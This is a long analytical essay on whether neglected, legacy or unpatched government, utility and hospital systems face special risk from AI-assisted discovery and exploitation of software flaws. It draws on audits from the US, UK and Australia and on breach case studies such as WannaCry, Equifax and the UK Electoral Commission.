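# Neglected Government and Infrastructure Systems and the Risk of AI-Driven Exploitation

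## Software flaws, repairs and the argument about neglected systems

Governments, water companies, power grids and hospitals run on software, and much of it is old. Some is no longer supported by its maker, and some has repairs available that nobody has installed. Attackers were getting in through such weaknesses long before modern AI, but AI systems can now search software for mistakes and help turn them into attacks. NCSC New Zealand's *The implications of Frontier AI models for cyber defence* (2026) warns managers in that country that attackers can then use what they find faster and on a larger scale. Agencies in Britain and the United States have given similar warnings. Whether old and poorly maintained public systems are in special danger depends on several separate claims.

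### The life of one flaw

Suppose a firm sells a program that organisations use to store and share documents, partly over the internet. The example is hypothetical, but the order of events is common. In 2012 a programmer writes the routine that decides who may open which file, and overlooks a case. The result is a vulnerability, or flaw, which is a mistake in software or its configuration that lets someone do what the system should forbid. An unchanged factory password is also a vulnerability, though it is fixed by changing a setting. The programmer's mistake does no harm for fourteen years. The program works, and no test happens to cover the overlooked case.

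A zero-day is a vulnerability for which no patch exists, because the maker does not yet know of it or has not yet fixed it. A patch is a change that the maker issues to remove a vulnerability. Definitions of a zero-day vary, which affects the statistics. The Google Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks attackers, calls a flaw a zero-day only if somebody maliciously used it before a patch came out. Google's figures therefore exclude flaws that were patched before any attacker used them, and nobody can count the flaws that remain undiscovered in working software.

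In March 2026 a researcher finds the mistake and reports it to the maker. An attacker might instead have written an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a vulnerability. Using a vulnerability to get into a system or disrupt it is called exploitation. The maker confirms the report, reserves a number for the flaw in a public catalogue and spends eight weeks writing and testing a patch. On 5 May it releases the patch and a description of the flaw, which is now a known vulnerability. Specialists also call this an n-day.

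Publishing a software flaw helps both customers, who learn that they have something to repair, and attackers, who learn that there is something to exploit. Attacks can follow within days. Greig, in the news report *Google* (2026), described a flaw in software from the security company BeyondTrust. Google's researchers saw one group of attackers exploiting it within four days of the flaw's publication, and five more groups within seven.

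The invented firm's customers install the patch at very different speeds. A bank installs it the same evening, so its repair time, the time from publication of a vulnerability to its removal from a particular system, is less than a day. A hospital tests the patch on a spare machine first, because its clinics depend on the program, then waits for a quiet Sunday and finishes on 24 May. By then it has spent nineteen days running an unpatched system, one for which a patch exists but has not been installed. If attackers moved as fast as they did in the BeyondTrust case, six groups would have had the last twelve of those days to try attacking it.

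A town council still runs the 2012 version, which is an unsupported system because the maker stopped issuing patches for it in 2021. It is also a legacy system, meaning an ageing one that is still in use and hard to maintain or replace. The council cannot remove the flaw, so it disconnects the machine from the internet and lets only staff inside the building use it. These restrictions are a compensating control, meaning protection placed around a system that its operator cannot patch.

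The last customer is a water utility. It runs a recent version that the patch would fix, but the employee who set the program up has retired and the program isn't listed in any inventory. In December the flaw is still there and the machine can still be reached from the internet. The utility's system is neglected, meaning that its operator leaves serious weaknesses unrepaired and unshielded for long periods, for whatever reason. The council's software is older and can't be patched, but it isn't neglected in this sense.

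In practice, old systems are often neglected too. The National Audit Office, Britain's public spending auditor, reports in *Government cyber resilience* (2025) that legacy systems are often easier to attack because their creators no longer update or support them, few people have the skills to maintain them, and they contain known vulnerabilities. It lists isolating these systems from the rest of the network as one way for departments to manage the risk. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which sets security rules for federal civilian agencies, is stricter about flaws that attackers are already using. Under its 2021 rules, explained in *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities*, an agency must apply the maker's update or, if the product has reached the end of its life or cannot be updated, remove it from the network.

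Until 5 May, all four customers were in nearly the same position because each ran the flawed software and none could patch it. Afterwards they differed in their exposure, meaning how many usable weaknesses a system has at a given time and how many attackers can reach them. Diligent patching provides most of the available defence against a known vulnerability but none against a zero-day, while shielding can help against both.

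### Catalogues of flaws, and the list of those in use

The number that the invented firm reserved belongs to the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme. The non-profit MITRE launched it in 1999 with US government sponsorship, and more than 460 bodies worldwide can now issue its numbers, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Unveils Roadmap to Modernize CVE Program*. These bodies can be software makers, research groups or open-source projects. A record begins as "reserved" and becomes "published" once the issuing body has supplied the number, a prose description and at least one public reference. A number that people should no longer use stays on the list, marked "rejected" so that readers know it is invalid.

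A hospital cannot judge how urgent a flaw is from a bare record. Many operators therefore turn to the National Vulnerability Database, where the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) adds details such as a severity score and a list of affected products. Submissions of new flaws grew by 263% between 2020 and 2025. NIST (2026) added details to nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but did not clear a backlog that began in early 2024. Since 15 April 2026 it has fully processed only flaws that meet its priority criteria. The rest still appear in the database, marked as lowest priority, and NIST acknowledges that some of them may be serious. An operator with a small staff and unusual software now has to assess more flaws itself than it did a year ago.

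The number of new CVE records has kept climbing. Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*, reports that the security company VulnCheck counted 100,222 for 2026 by 13 November. Another count stood at 97,664 a day later, against 48,150 for the whole of 2025. A VulnCheck researcher attributes most of the growth to people searching code with AI. According to the Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of such figures, the number also grew because more organisations are now allowed to file records. For that reason, it does not calculate the share of published flaws that attackers exploit. VulnCheck does, and finds that the share has held steady at about 1.4%. This percentage is best read as a rough sign that attackers use very few of the flaws in the catalogue.

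CISA keeps a separate list of flaws that attackers are known to have used, the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue. It created the list in November 2021, reasoning that agencies were spending effort on thousands of flaws that attackers might never use. *BOD 22-01*, the CISA order behind the list, cited a study of data going back to 2019 in which attackers had used less than 4% of all known vulnerabilities. Of those, they used 42% on the day of disclosure, half within two days and three quarters within 28 days. They took up the remaining quarter only after four weeks or more, when a patch had usually been available for some time.

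To enter the list, a flaw needs a CVE number, reliable evidence that someone has exploited it in a real attack, and a clear action for the operator to take. Failed attempts count as evidence, even those against decoy machines that researchers set up to attract attackers. Scanning the internet for vulnerable machines does not count, and neither does a researcher's demonstration that an attack would work. Removing an unsupported product from the network qualifies as a clear action, so flaws in unsupported software can appear on the list. SecurityWeek noted that researchers had discovered some of the flaws more than a decade before CISA listed them. The list held 1,814 entries on 5 December 2026, according to 0dayNews' *CISA KEV remediation deadlines*.

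The list gives only a minimum count, because it can't include vulnerabilities exploited only in attacks that nobody noticed, and attacks are easiest to miss on poorly monitored systems. Other trackers use different criteria. Google's researchers counted 141 exploited vulnerabilities between January and August 2026, already more than the 127 in all of 2025. The Zero Day Clock, which merges CISA's list with several others, shows 674 new listings for the same eight months.

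Publication of software flaws has grown faster than their known exploitation. Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat-research arm, found that published flaws rose 105% from a year earlier, while additions to CISA's list of exploited flaws rose 37% (Hinton, 2026, *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*). Microsoft's monthly releases show a similar pattern on a smaller scale. They covered about 100 flaws on average before June 2026. The October release covered 1,415, and attackers had used one of them.

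### Risk as likelihood times harm

With so many flaws and so few in use, an operator has to choose what to repair first, and the usual guide is risk:

risk = likelihood of a break-in × harm if it happens

A system that is less likely to suffer a break-in can still carry more risk, measured as expected loss, as two invented examples show. A council's archive has a 20% chance of a break-in over a year, and a break-in would cost £50,000, so the expected loss is £10,000. A hospital's appointment system has only a 2% chance, but a break-in there would cost £5 million, so the expected loss is £100,000, ten times the archive's.

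Nobody knows such figures with much precision, so officials mostly use ratings. In March 2024, British departments reported at least 228 legacy systems and rated 63 of them red, meaning that operational and security problems were both likely and potentially serious. The National Audit Office found these assessments limited because they mixed security with other criteria. Some harm is also hard to measure in money. After a June 2024 attack on a company that ran pathology services for hospitals in south-east London, two hospital trusts postponed 10,152 outpatient appointments and 1,710 planned procedures.

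American federal rules now follow the same logic. In June 2026 CISA (2026) issued a directive that bases the urgency of a repair on four things: whether outsiders can reach the machine, whether the flaw is on the exploited list, whether attackers can automate its use, and how much an attacker could then do on the machine. The first three concern likelihood and the fourth concerns harm, but only technical harm, so a postponed operation does not count. The shortest deadline fell to three days, according to HSToday's *CISA Issues New Directive Improving How Federal Agencies Prioritize*. On Tuesday 27 October, DiMolfetta (2026) reported such an order in *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws*. PHP is a programming language that many websites use. Agencies had until that Thursday to address the flaws, and it was still unclear how many attacks had succeeded.

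### What counts as AI-driven exploitation

AI-driven exploitation is a break-in in which an AI system does a substantial part of finding or using the weakness, whether or not people direct it closely. The term covers both an attacker who has an AI model write a single exploit and does the rest by hand, and one who gives an AI agent a target and leaves it to work. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* describes a case of the first kind, in which an attacker had a zero-day exploit, which Google believes AI helped to develop, and planned to use it widely. Google's discovery of the flaw may have prevented the attack, in which case no break-in occurred.

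Much criminal use of AI falls outside the definition. A phishing email written by AI, which tricks its reader into handing over a password or opening a harmful file, does not count on its own because the AI has neither found nor used a flaw in the system. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) makes a similar distinction in its May 2025 assessment, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*. The NCSC treats deceiving people as a separate use of AI from finding and exploiting flaws, and expects the most significant development in finding and exploiting flaws.

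An AI research agent from the company Hacktron AI found the BeyondTrust flaw on its own, which sped up the discovery. The agent was doing research, and the flaw then went through ordinary disclosure. Attacks followed, but Google's account of them does not report that the attackers used AI, and the break-ins may have been entirely conventional. Such cases still matter to the argument about neglected systems, because an unrepaired machine is exposed to a newly published flaw whether a person or an AI found it.

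### The argument in six premises

The NCSC assessment contains an early official version of that argument. The agency judged that AI would almost certainly improve attackers' ability to exploit known vulnerabilities by 2027, and so increase attacks on systems without the latest fixes. AI would help defenders too, but there was only a remote chance that all of them would have it by then. The agency therefore expected a "digital divide" between systems that keep pace and a large proportion that do not. A year later its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a surge of urgent updates as AI uncovers hidden flaws, according to The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’*. This will not help products that no longer receive updates, and the agency advised replacing them or getting the maker's support restored, according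 to the trade outlet SC Media.

Taken apart, the argument rests on six premises.

1. Many important systems are neglected. The claim concerns systems that governments, utilities and hospitals depend on, and it requires more than old age: the operators must have left serious weaknesses open and unshielded for long periods.

2. Neglect has let attackers in before. In past break-ins, that is, attackers came through weaknesses that the operator could have repaired or shielded in time, and not only through zero-days or deceived employees.

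3. Faster discovery of flaws raises the exposure of neglected systems more than that of maintained ones. This is a comparison, and it turns on how quickly each kind of operator removes flaws once they are public.

4. AI systems can find and use such flaws, and attackers use AI systems to do it. Tests can establish the first half. Only evidence from real attacks can establish the second.

5. Break-ins to these systems do serious harm. The harm may be stolen records or cancelled treatment. It may also be physical, where the break-in reaches an industrial control system, the computers that run equipment such as pumps, valves and breakers.

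6. Operators cannot close the gap in time. Neither patching and replacement nor compensating controls will spread fast enough, even with AI to help the defenders.

The first two premises could have appeared in an auditor's report fifteen years ago, since AI first comes up in the third and fourth. Without the third, AI might still make every system less safe, but the argument would give no reason to single out neglected ones. The fifth premise covers the harm part of the risk formula, and the others all concern likelihood. The sixth determines how long the danger lasts, which would be only a few years if operators can catch up.

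## Which systems count as neglected

The first premise is that many systems that governments, utilities and hospitals depend on are neglected. Most of the public evidence comes from audits that counted something other than neglected systems, usually old ones, and writers often treat the two as the same. In Information Age's *AI agents are raising the stakes for Australia's legacy IT* (2026), Abu Barkat Ullah defines legacy technology as older equipment or software that its maker no longer supports, that operators cannot properly patch, or that does not meet current security requirements. This definition covers several different conditions, and an old system in good repair may not meet it.

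### Four conditions that can occur separately

A system is neglected if it has serious weaknesses that have long been neither repaired nor shielded from attack. A system can be legacy, unsupported, unpatched or neglected without being any of the other three, as some hypothetical examples show.

A pensions agency runs a program from 1975 on current hardware, installs every patch and employs people who understand the code. Its system is legacy, but it is not unsupported, unpatched or neglected. An office building has a two-year-old door-entry system whose maker has gone bankrupt. The system is unsupported, but it is new, easy to replace, not missing any patches and not connected to any network. The hospital in the earlier example ran an unpatched system for nineteen days while it tested the patch, which was ordinary caution. A council bought a server two years ago and has installed every patch,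 but it never changed the factory password, and anyone on the internet can reach the login page. The server is neglected even though it is modern, supported and fully patched, and a count of legacy systems would not include it.

Real systems are often harder to classify. Suppose a utility installs a new server in January, the maker releases a patch for a serious flaw in February, and nobody applies it until December. The server was unpatched from the day of the release. At some point it also became neglected, but the definition doesn't set a number of days, and no fixed number would stay right for long. A month's delay is much more dangerous if attackers usually exploit a flaw within days than if they need half a year. One official limit is CISA's shortest deadline, which is three days for the most urgent flaws.

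Safety rules that delay patches can also make it harder to decide whether a system is neglected. Suppose a regulator has certified a radiotherapy machine in one configuration, and the hospital may not change the software until the maker has tested the patch and the regulator has approved it. Installing the patch early could endanger patients. The hospital can still move the machine to a separate part of its network, away from email and web browsing, and if it does, the machine is not neglected despite being unpatched. If the hospital leaves the machine where any infected office computer can reach it, the machine is neglected, even though the hospital has followed the safety rules. Operators of the controllers that run pumps and breakers can face similar restrictions on patching.

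Open-source software, whose code anyone may read, copy and change, is harder still to classify. Volunteers maintain much of it, and companies build it into commercial products. If the volunteers stop maintaining a component, they may not announce that support has ended. The company may keep patching its own code, so the product counts as supported even though that component is not, and a hospital that bought the product probably doesn't know it contains the component. However, the company or a capable customer can write the missing fix itself, which buyers of closed software can rarely do. An auditor who records only a yes or no for each system's support will miss products that are partly supported.

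### Eleven federal systems

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits US federal agencies for Congress, has published detailed evidence on how age and support relate. For *Information Technology* (2025), GAO asked 24 major agencies to each name the three legacy systems that most needed modernising, and received 69. It scored each system on 16 attributes, such as age, vendor support, programming language, cybersecurity risk and operating cost, and selected the 11 with the highest scores. GAO withheld their names to avoid giving attackers a list of targets. In a GAO podcast interview, *Which Critical Government IT Systems Are Most In Need of Modernization?* (2025), Kevin Walsh, the GAO director responsible, said the systems' uses include tax processing, finance, biometrics and the control of dams and power plants.

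| Department or agency | Age in years | Hardware and software supported | Modernisation plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | 60 | Yes | None |
| Treasury (first system) | 59 | Yes | Incomplete |
| Health and Human Services | 55 | Yes | Incomplete |
| Treasury (second system) | 51 | Yes | Incomplete |
| Environmental Protection Agency | 51 | No | Complete, to finish December 2028 |
| Agriculture | 41 | Yes | Incomplete, to finish 2031 |
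| Transportation | 31 | No | Incomplete, to finish 2030 |
| Commerce | 30 | Unknown | Incomplete |
| Homeland Security | 30 | No | Complete, to finish September 2026 |
| Energy | 25 | Yes | None |
| Interior | 23 | No | Complete, to finish August 2027 |

The oldest system, at the Department of Defense, still has vendor support, but the youngest, at the Department of the Interior, does not. Defense has presumably replaced the hardware more than once in 60 years while keeping the program, which still uses a legacy programming language. Commerce is listed as "unknown" because three of its bureaus manage their own hardware for the system, and officials did not know what the Census Bureau, one of the three, was running.

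The six supported systems average 48.5 years old and the four unsupported ones about 34. GAO's selection method can produce this gap even if age and support are unrelated across the government as a whole, so the gap does not show that older federal systems tend to be better supported. GAO's score took account of both age and vendor support, so a very old system could reach the top eleven with its support intact, but a younger one needed other faults. The table does show that an old system can still have vendor support, since it lists several that do.

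Seven of the eleven systems operate with known vulnerabilities. Only four of the eleven are unsupported and the support status of one is unknown, so at least two of the seven must be supported. These supported systems are probably vulnerable because the vendor supports the machine and its operating system, but not the program that the agency wrote for itself decades ago. The agency has to patch that program itself, and it can do so only while it employs people who can read the code. Both Treasury systems use COBOL and assembly language, which fewer and fewer programmers know.

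Walsh conflated the conditions in the interview when he said of older systems that "they're no longer being patched", which is hard to reconcile with six of his eleven systems having supported hardware and software. He was more careful when asked whether old, disconnected systems are harder to break into, and answered yes and no. He said an earlier GAO review had found the Defense Department using floppy disks as a backup for nuclear systems, which would be hard to hack, and that most hackers would not bother to learn 1980s technology to attack something nobody uses. But he said hackers working for China, Russia, Iran or North Korea would. Obscurity therefore protects an old system only while learning its technology takes more effort than the target is worth to an attacker, and AI may reduce that effort.

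GAO also checked whether each agency's plan included milestones, a description of the work and a decision about what to do with the old system. Three plans had all of these and six had gaps. Defense and Energy had no plan, although Defense had reportedly begun modernising its system anyway. The three complete plans are all for unsupported systems, while the two systems without a plan are still supported. With so few cases this may be chance, but a plausible reason is that an agency can more easily put off replacing a system while the vendor still issues patches. The work is slow. By February 2025, agencies had finished modernising three of the ten systems on a similar list GAO drew up in 2019, and four of the ten reappear among the eleven.

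The seven systems with known vulnerabilities are the candidates for neglect in the strict sense. The clearest is at the Environmental Protection Agency, which runs hardware that the manufacturers no longer support and cannot remove the vulnerabilities without modernising the system. The agency plans to finish that work in December 2028. If it has cut the system off from attackers in the meantime, the system is unsupported but not neglected, so GAO's count of vulnerabilities is not enough to establish neglect. Seven in eleven is also not an estimate for federal systems generally, because the agencies nominated their worst cases and GAO then picked the worst of those.

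### Britain's old systems and its newer ones

British auditors have figures for many more systems, though with less detail on each. The 228 legacy systems counted in March 2024 belonged to 27 departments, which may not have found all of theirs. Of the 228, 63 were rated red. The National Audit Office reported that departments had no fully funded plan to remediate 120 of the systems. Remediation can mean patching a system, modernising it or moving it to the cloud. Most of the 120 were rated below red. Departments had fully funded plans for 49 of the 63 red systems but for only 59 of the other 165.

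That order of priorities seems sensible, but it depends on ratings that came from the departments' own assessments and were not detailed. Funding is also a poor measure of neglect. A system waiting for money may be well isolated, and a fully funded plan does not protect a system until someone carries it out.

GovAssure, a separate scheme that the Cabinet Office launched in April 2023, examined only systems that the government did not class as legacy. Thirty-five organisations assessed 72 systems critical to their services, and independent reviewers then checked 58 of them. The reviews found significant gaps, including low levels of asset management, protective monitoring and response planning across departments. In April 2024, officials told ministers that the risk to government was "extremely high".

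Those 58 reviews are the closest British evidence on new servers that nobody patches. An organisation with weak asset management lacks a reliable record of what it runs, like the invented water utility whose program appeared in no inventory, so it cannot be sure it is patching every machine. With weak monitoring, it may not notice a break-in. But the reviewers assessed security practices and did not count missing patches, so their work does not show how many of the 58 systems were neglected. The sample was also small. Most organisations put forward one to three systems, and officials believe the 72 are a small proportion of the government's critical systems.

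GovAssure also found that organisations' self-assessments largely overestimated their resilience, especially among the weaker organisations. If departments also overestimated the resilience of their legacy systems, the count of 63 red ratings is too low. But they may instead have exaggerated the danger to attract funding, and without independent checks nobody can tell which error is larger.

The Cabinet Office left legacy systems out of GovAssure because many of its recommended controls would not apply to them. As a result, the government has no detailed assessment of the security risk from these systems, or of how well departments have managed that risk by isolating them or testing them for vulnerabilities. An auditor would need this information to tell a neglected system from one that is merely old. The National Audit Office judged that the legacy systems are "likely to be worse" than the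 ones GovAssure covered. It is probably right, because many of them do not work with modern access controls, but no one has compared the two groups.

A year later, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Government Cyber Action Plan* (2026) linked age to danger more strongly. It estimated that 28% of the government's technology estate is legacy "and therefore highly vulnerable to attack". (By coincidence, departments also rated 28% of the 228 legacy systems red.) Most of the eleven American systems still have supported hardware and software, which gives reason to doubt that a legacy system is necessarily highly vulnerable. The GovAssure results also cast doubt on the safety of the other 72%. The 28% figure could therefore overstate or understate how much government technology is highly vulnerable.

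Ian Murray, the minister responsible, made a more defensible claim in the plan's foreword when he wrote that modern security measures often cannot defend legacy systems. Walsh gave the American example of GAO's eleven systems, eight of which cannot adopt zero trust, an approach in which a network checks users' identities each time they request access to something, not only when they log in. Agencies must adopt it by 2033. If this is typical, part of the danger of old systems is that they are hard to protect with modern security, whatever flaws they contain.

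The action plan also dropped the government's 2022 target of making every public organisation resilient to known vulnerabilities and attack methods by 2030, which the government now says it cannot meet. It has created a Government Cyber Unit, with more than £210 million of central investment, to speed up the work. An organisation resilient to known vulnerabilities would have few or no neglected systems, so ministers in effect accepted that some public bodies will probably still have them in 2030. This supports the first premise more directly than any count of old machines, although ministers did not give a number.

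### Australia, hospitals and local councils

Australian officials measure how old technology affects security instead of counting old systems. The Australian Signals Directorate's *The Commonwealth Cyber Security Posture in 2025* (2026) relies mainly on an annual survey, which 94% of federal government bodies answered. IDM's *Legacy IT Still Blocking Government Cyber Uplift* reports that 59% of those bodies said legacy technology had affected their ability to adopt the Essential Eight, the directorate's list of basic protections, which includes prompt patching. TechRepublic's *Australian Government Agencies Failing to Keep Up With Cyber Security Change* put the share at 52% in 2023 and 71% in 2024.

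These are percentages of organisations, so a large agency with one troublesome old system counts the same as a small one that runs on nothing else. The share also rose by 19 points in one year and fell by 12 in the next. Governments don't usually acquire or retire old systems that quickly, so agencies' awareness or the standard they judged themselves by probably changed too. Still, the survey is better evidence of neglect than a count of old systems, because it links old technology to protections that organisations tried to put in place but could not, or could only partly.

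The US Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs a large health service for former members of the armed forces, is one of the better-documented hospital cases. It keeps patients' records in a system more than 30 years old. According to GAO's *Federal Efforts to Update Old IT are Years Behind Schedule* (2025), the department tried and failed to replace the system three times between 2001 and 2018. It paused a fourth attempt in 2023 after clinicians and other users raised concerns, and in March 2025 the department still had no date for the new system's full operation. The old system is clearly legacy, but that doesn't make it neglected, because a department that cannot replace a system may still be looking after it.

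There is less evidence about systems outside central government. The National Audit Office did not examine the resilience of local councils or the National Health Service, and the Cabinet Office had told it that there was no clear view of resilience across the wider public sector. GAO's eleven systems all belong to federal agencies, but cities, counties and private companies run most American water systems and hospitals. Small operators may well be worse off than ministries because they have fewer specialists, but the national audits don't show whether they are.

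The first premise is therefore better supported for central government than for hospitals and utilities, which it also covers. Many important government systems are old, and some run with known vulnerabilities that their operators do not expect to remove for years. There is no public count of how many are also unshielded, and governments may not know.

### Money, staff and the question of blame

Keeping old systems running uses up money that could replace them. The US federal government spends more than $100 billion a year on information technology, about 80% of it on operating and maintaining existing systems, though by no means all of that goes to legacy systems. The British government estimated that nearly half of its £4.7 billion technology spending in 2019 went to keeping legacy systems running. An agency that wants to replace an old system has to pay for the new one while still paying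 to run the old one.

Replacement can also go wrong. In 2018, the Federal Aviation Administration failed in an attempt to update the equipment that controllers and pilots use to talk to each other, some of it more than 30 years old. It expects to finish its second attempt in 2035. When the Department of Education launched a new student aid application system in 2023, errors affected about 30% of the forms. An official who has watched such a project fail has a legitimate reason to leave a working system alone, even if its security is poor.

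Staff shortages make both problems worse. In 2023–24, one in three cyber security posts in British central government was vacant or filled by a temporary worker, and in several departments more than half the posts in the security team were vacant. Temporary staff cost at least twice as much as permanent civil servants, and they filled 70% of the posts for security architects, who design a system's defences. Officials expected 751 vacancies by 2030. They thought their recruitment and training schemes could fill 399 of them with full funding, which the schemes did not have in January 2025.

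Calling a system "neglected" can unfairly blame its operators for budgets that others set. The team that has to install the patches does not choose civil service pay scales or hiring freezes. The British Treasury sets separate limits for day-to-day and capital spending, and some departments that might have invested in equipment lacked the day-to-day money to support it. The US State Department fell behind in replacing its old passport and visa systems partly because income from application fees dropped during the Covid-19 pandemic.

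But neglect can also result from operators' choices. In 2021 the British government announced £2.6 billion for cyber security and legacy technology, of which £1.3 billion went to departments. By April 2024 some departments had significantly cut back their security programmes to fund other priorities. Many departmental boards had no member with digital or security expertise, and the National Audit Office found that leaders did not always recognise how cyber risk was relevant to their goals.

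The Australian survey asked agencies why they still used legacy technology. In 2024 the most common main reason was that they had not made upgrades a priority (25%), followed by a lack of dedicated funding (24%). In 2025 the leading answers were a lack of funding (34%) and the lack of a viable replacement (30%). Agencies have a motive to mention money before their own priorities, so the 2024 answer is more informative. Information Age reports that the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, has argued that the underlying problems are often about governance, meaning who is responsible for replacing a system, who pays, and whether a replacement exists.

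The objection is fair to raise against the word "neglected", but it doesn't refute the premise. A weakness is equally useful to an attacker whether it stays open because a finance ministry refused the money or because a manager forgot about it, which is why the definition says "for whatever reason". The cause does matter in choosing a remedy. A strict deadline may move an operator that has the means to act but hasn't. It does little to help one that has neither money nor staff, and it puts that operator in breach of a rule. Murray takes both views in his foreword. He admits "historical underinvestment" and, a paragraph later, tells public sector leaders that each of them is directly accountable and must urgently invest in replacing old systems.

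In the United States, responsibility extends to the White House and Congress. In 2016, GAO recommended that the Office of Management and Budget, the president's budget office, tell agencies to identify the old systems they needed to modernise. The office drafted guidance but never finalised it. In July 2025, GAO asked Congress to consider requiring modernisation plans by law, and by February 2026 Congress had not done so.

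The U.S. House of Representatives' *Legacy IT Reduction Act of 2026* (2026) followed in April. The bill would require each major agency to list its legacy systems within a year and produce a plan to modernise them within two. The suggested contents of the list include the date of the last update, the vendor and whether the system connects to newer ones, but omit known vulnerabilities and protective measures, so even a complete list might not reveal which systems are neglected. The bill authorises no new money. It had no apparent companion in the Senate when MeriTalk's *House Bill Takes Aim at Cutting Federal Agency Legacy IT Tech* covered it, and it seems to have made little progress since.

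Federal agencies can apply to one dedicated source of money, the Technology Modernization Fund. By June 2025 it had put about $1.03 billion into 68 projects over some seven years, according to GAO's *Technology Modernization Fund* (2026). That total is roughly 1% of what the government spends on technology in a single year. Seven of the projects had already been abandoned. The fund's legal authority lapsed in December 2025, so its managers could not make new investments, according to Nextgov's *Funding bill extends TMF and cyber measures through September* (2026). In February, a House committee voted 42 to 0 for a bill to reform the fund, according to the legislative tracker FastDemocracy's *Modernizing Government Technology Reform Act* (2025). The latest extension keeps the fund going only until 11 December 2026, according to Smith's *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11*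 (September 2026).

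## Whether neglect caused past break-ins

Audits can show that a system is poorly maintained, but not that poor maintenance ever let attackers in. Evidence for the second premise must come from inquiries into particular break-ins. The main test is whether the attackers would have failed if the operator had installed a patch on time or had been running supported software. Neglect can also help attackers spread to other machines once they are inside, or delay the victim's recovery. In some well-known cases it did serious damage in these ways even though the attackers probably got in by other means.

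### Break-ins through known flaws

In four well-documented cases, attackers used vulnerabilities that had been public for between eleven days and several months.

| Victim | Patch or public warning | Break-in | Days between | Length of attackers' access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English health service | 17 March 2017 (first alert) | 12 May 2017 | 56 | Less than a day |
| Equifax | 8 March 2017 | 13 May 2017 (start of theft) | 66 | About 76 days |
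| UK Electoral Commission | May 2021 (last patch) | 24 August 2021 | At least 85 | 429 days |
| A US federal agency | 30 June 2024 | 11 July 2024 | 11 | About three weeks |

The attack on the health service was part of WannaCry, an outbreak of ransomware, which is software that locks a victim's files and demands payment. It hit more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries. The National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017) found that WannaCry locked staff out of devices at 34 of England's 236 NHS trusts, the bodies that run hospitals and related services, and at 595 GP practices. Another 46 trusts reported disruption without infection, some because they had shut down their own systems as a precaution. Officials counted 6,912 cancelled appointments and estimated the total at about 19,500. Five trusts had to send some emergency patients elsewhere. No NHS organisation paid the ransom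 or reported harm to a patient, and in 2018 the health department estimated the total cost at £92 million.

Most of the infected devices ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported and had patched that March. NHS Digital, the health service's technology agency, had told trusts on 17 March and again on 28 April to install the patch. About 5% of the health service's computers and medical equipment still ran Windows XP, which Microsoft no longer supported, but replacing every XP machine would not have prevented most of the infections. The high share of Windows 7 among infected devices does not show that XP machines were any safer, because more than 90% of all NHS devices ran Windows 7.

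Timely patching would have protected the Windows 7 machines. Microsoft did not issue a patch for XP until just after the attack, but trusts could have isolated their XP machines from the rest of the network, though this was not always easy. Some MRI scanners had XP built in, and only their suppliers could update them. Any trust, patched or not, could also have kept the infection out by managing the firewalls that filter traffic between its network and the internet. The ICO's *NHS cyber attack* quotes a statement by Amyas Morse, then head of the National Audit Office, calling the attack "relatively unsophisticated".

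Hospital staff have to test updates before installing them, so eight weeks without a patch is not necessarily neglect. The stronger evidence of neglect predates those eight weeks. In 2014 the government told trusts to plan their move off Windows XP. NHS Digital inspected security at 88 trusts before the attack and none passed, but it had no power to make them act. The health department also had no formal way of checking whether trusts followed its alerts.

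Equifax is a private company that collects Americans' credit histories, but the US tax authority, the Social Security Administration and the Postal Service used it to check people's identities. According to GAO's *Data Protection* (2018), a government team published a warning about a flaw in a common open-source web component on 8 March 2017. Two days later, unknown people scanned Equifax's systems and found the flaw on a website where consumers could dispute errors in their records. They got in but took nothing. The theft began on 13 May, in what Equifax officials described as a separate incident.

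Equifax had tried to patch the flaw. It sent the warning to its administrators, but the mailing list was out of date, so the people responsible for the website never received it. The company then scanned its network, but the scan missed the flaw, so Equifax did not know the website was exposed.

The stolen records covered about 148 million people by the final count. In 2019 Equifax agreed to pay at least $575 million to settle claims by federal and state authorities, according to the US consumer protection agency, the FTC (2019). In the House Oversight Committee's *Committee Releases Report Revealing New Information on Equifax Data Breach* (2018), Republican staff judged the breach "entirely preventable". That is a fair verdict on the theft, because Equifax had more than two months to install the patch, but it is less fair on the first intrusion. The intruders found the flaw two days after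 the warning, when many careful organisations would still have been testing the patch.

The Electoral Commission, which oversees elections in the United Kingdom, left flaws in its email server unfixed for months after Microsoft released patches for them in April and May 2021. Attackers used the flaws on 24 August and could reach the names and home addresses of about 40 million people on the electoral register. A second group entered through the same flaws in October. Oliver Dowden, then deputy prime minister, later told Parliament that Chinese state-linked groups were "highly likely" to have been responsible, Computer Weekly reported.

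The commission had a chance to discover the break-in early. On 28 October 2021 an employee noticed that the server was sending spam. The commission cleaned the server and told the National Cyber Security Centre, which strongly recommended a wider investigation. But according to the ICO's *Reprimand*, the commission treated the incident as isolated and did only limited work on the old servers because it was preparing to move to the cloud. The attackers kept their access for another year. A plan to replace a system can therefore temporarily worsen neglect, since money spent on the old one seems wasted.

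The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, reprimanded the commission in 2024. Greenberg reported in *ICO* that the regulator's deputy commissioner thought it "highly likely" that basic steps such as patching and password management would have prevented the breach. The servers also had eight vulnerabilities that these attackers did not use, and 178 active accounts had passwords identical or similar to those the service desk had issued. If the commission had fixed only the flaws that the attackers used, the attackers might have found another way in. The commission needed a regular patching routine, which the ICO found it lacked.

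The federal agency's case is harder to call neglect. CISA described the break-in in September 2025 without naming the agency. Attackers entered on 11 July 2024 through a flaw in software for sharing map data, eleven days after the flaw became public, and used it again on 24 July to enter a second server. CISA added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on 15 July, and the agency's deadline for fixing it had not passed when the attackers entered the second server. A faster patch would have kept them out, but the agency was within the rules. Its monitoring was worse, because nobody was continuously reviewing the security alerts, and the attackers went unnoticed for about three weeks.

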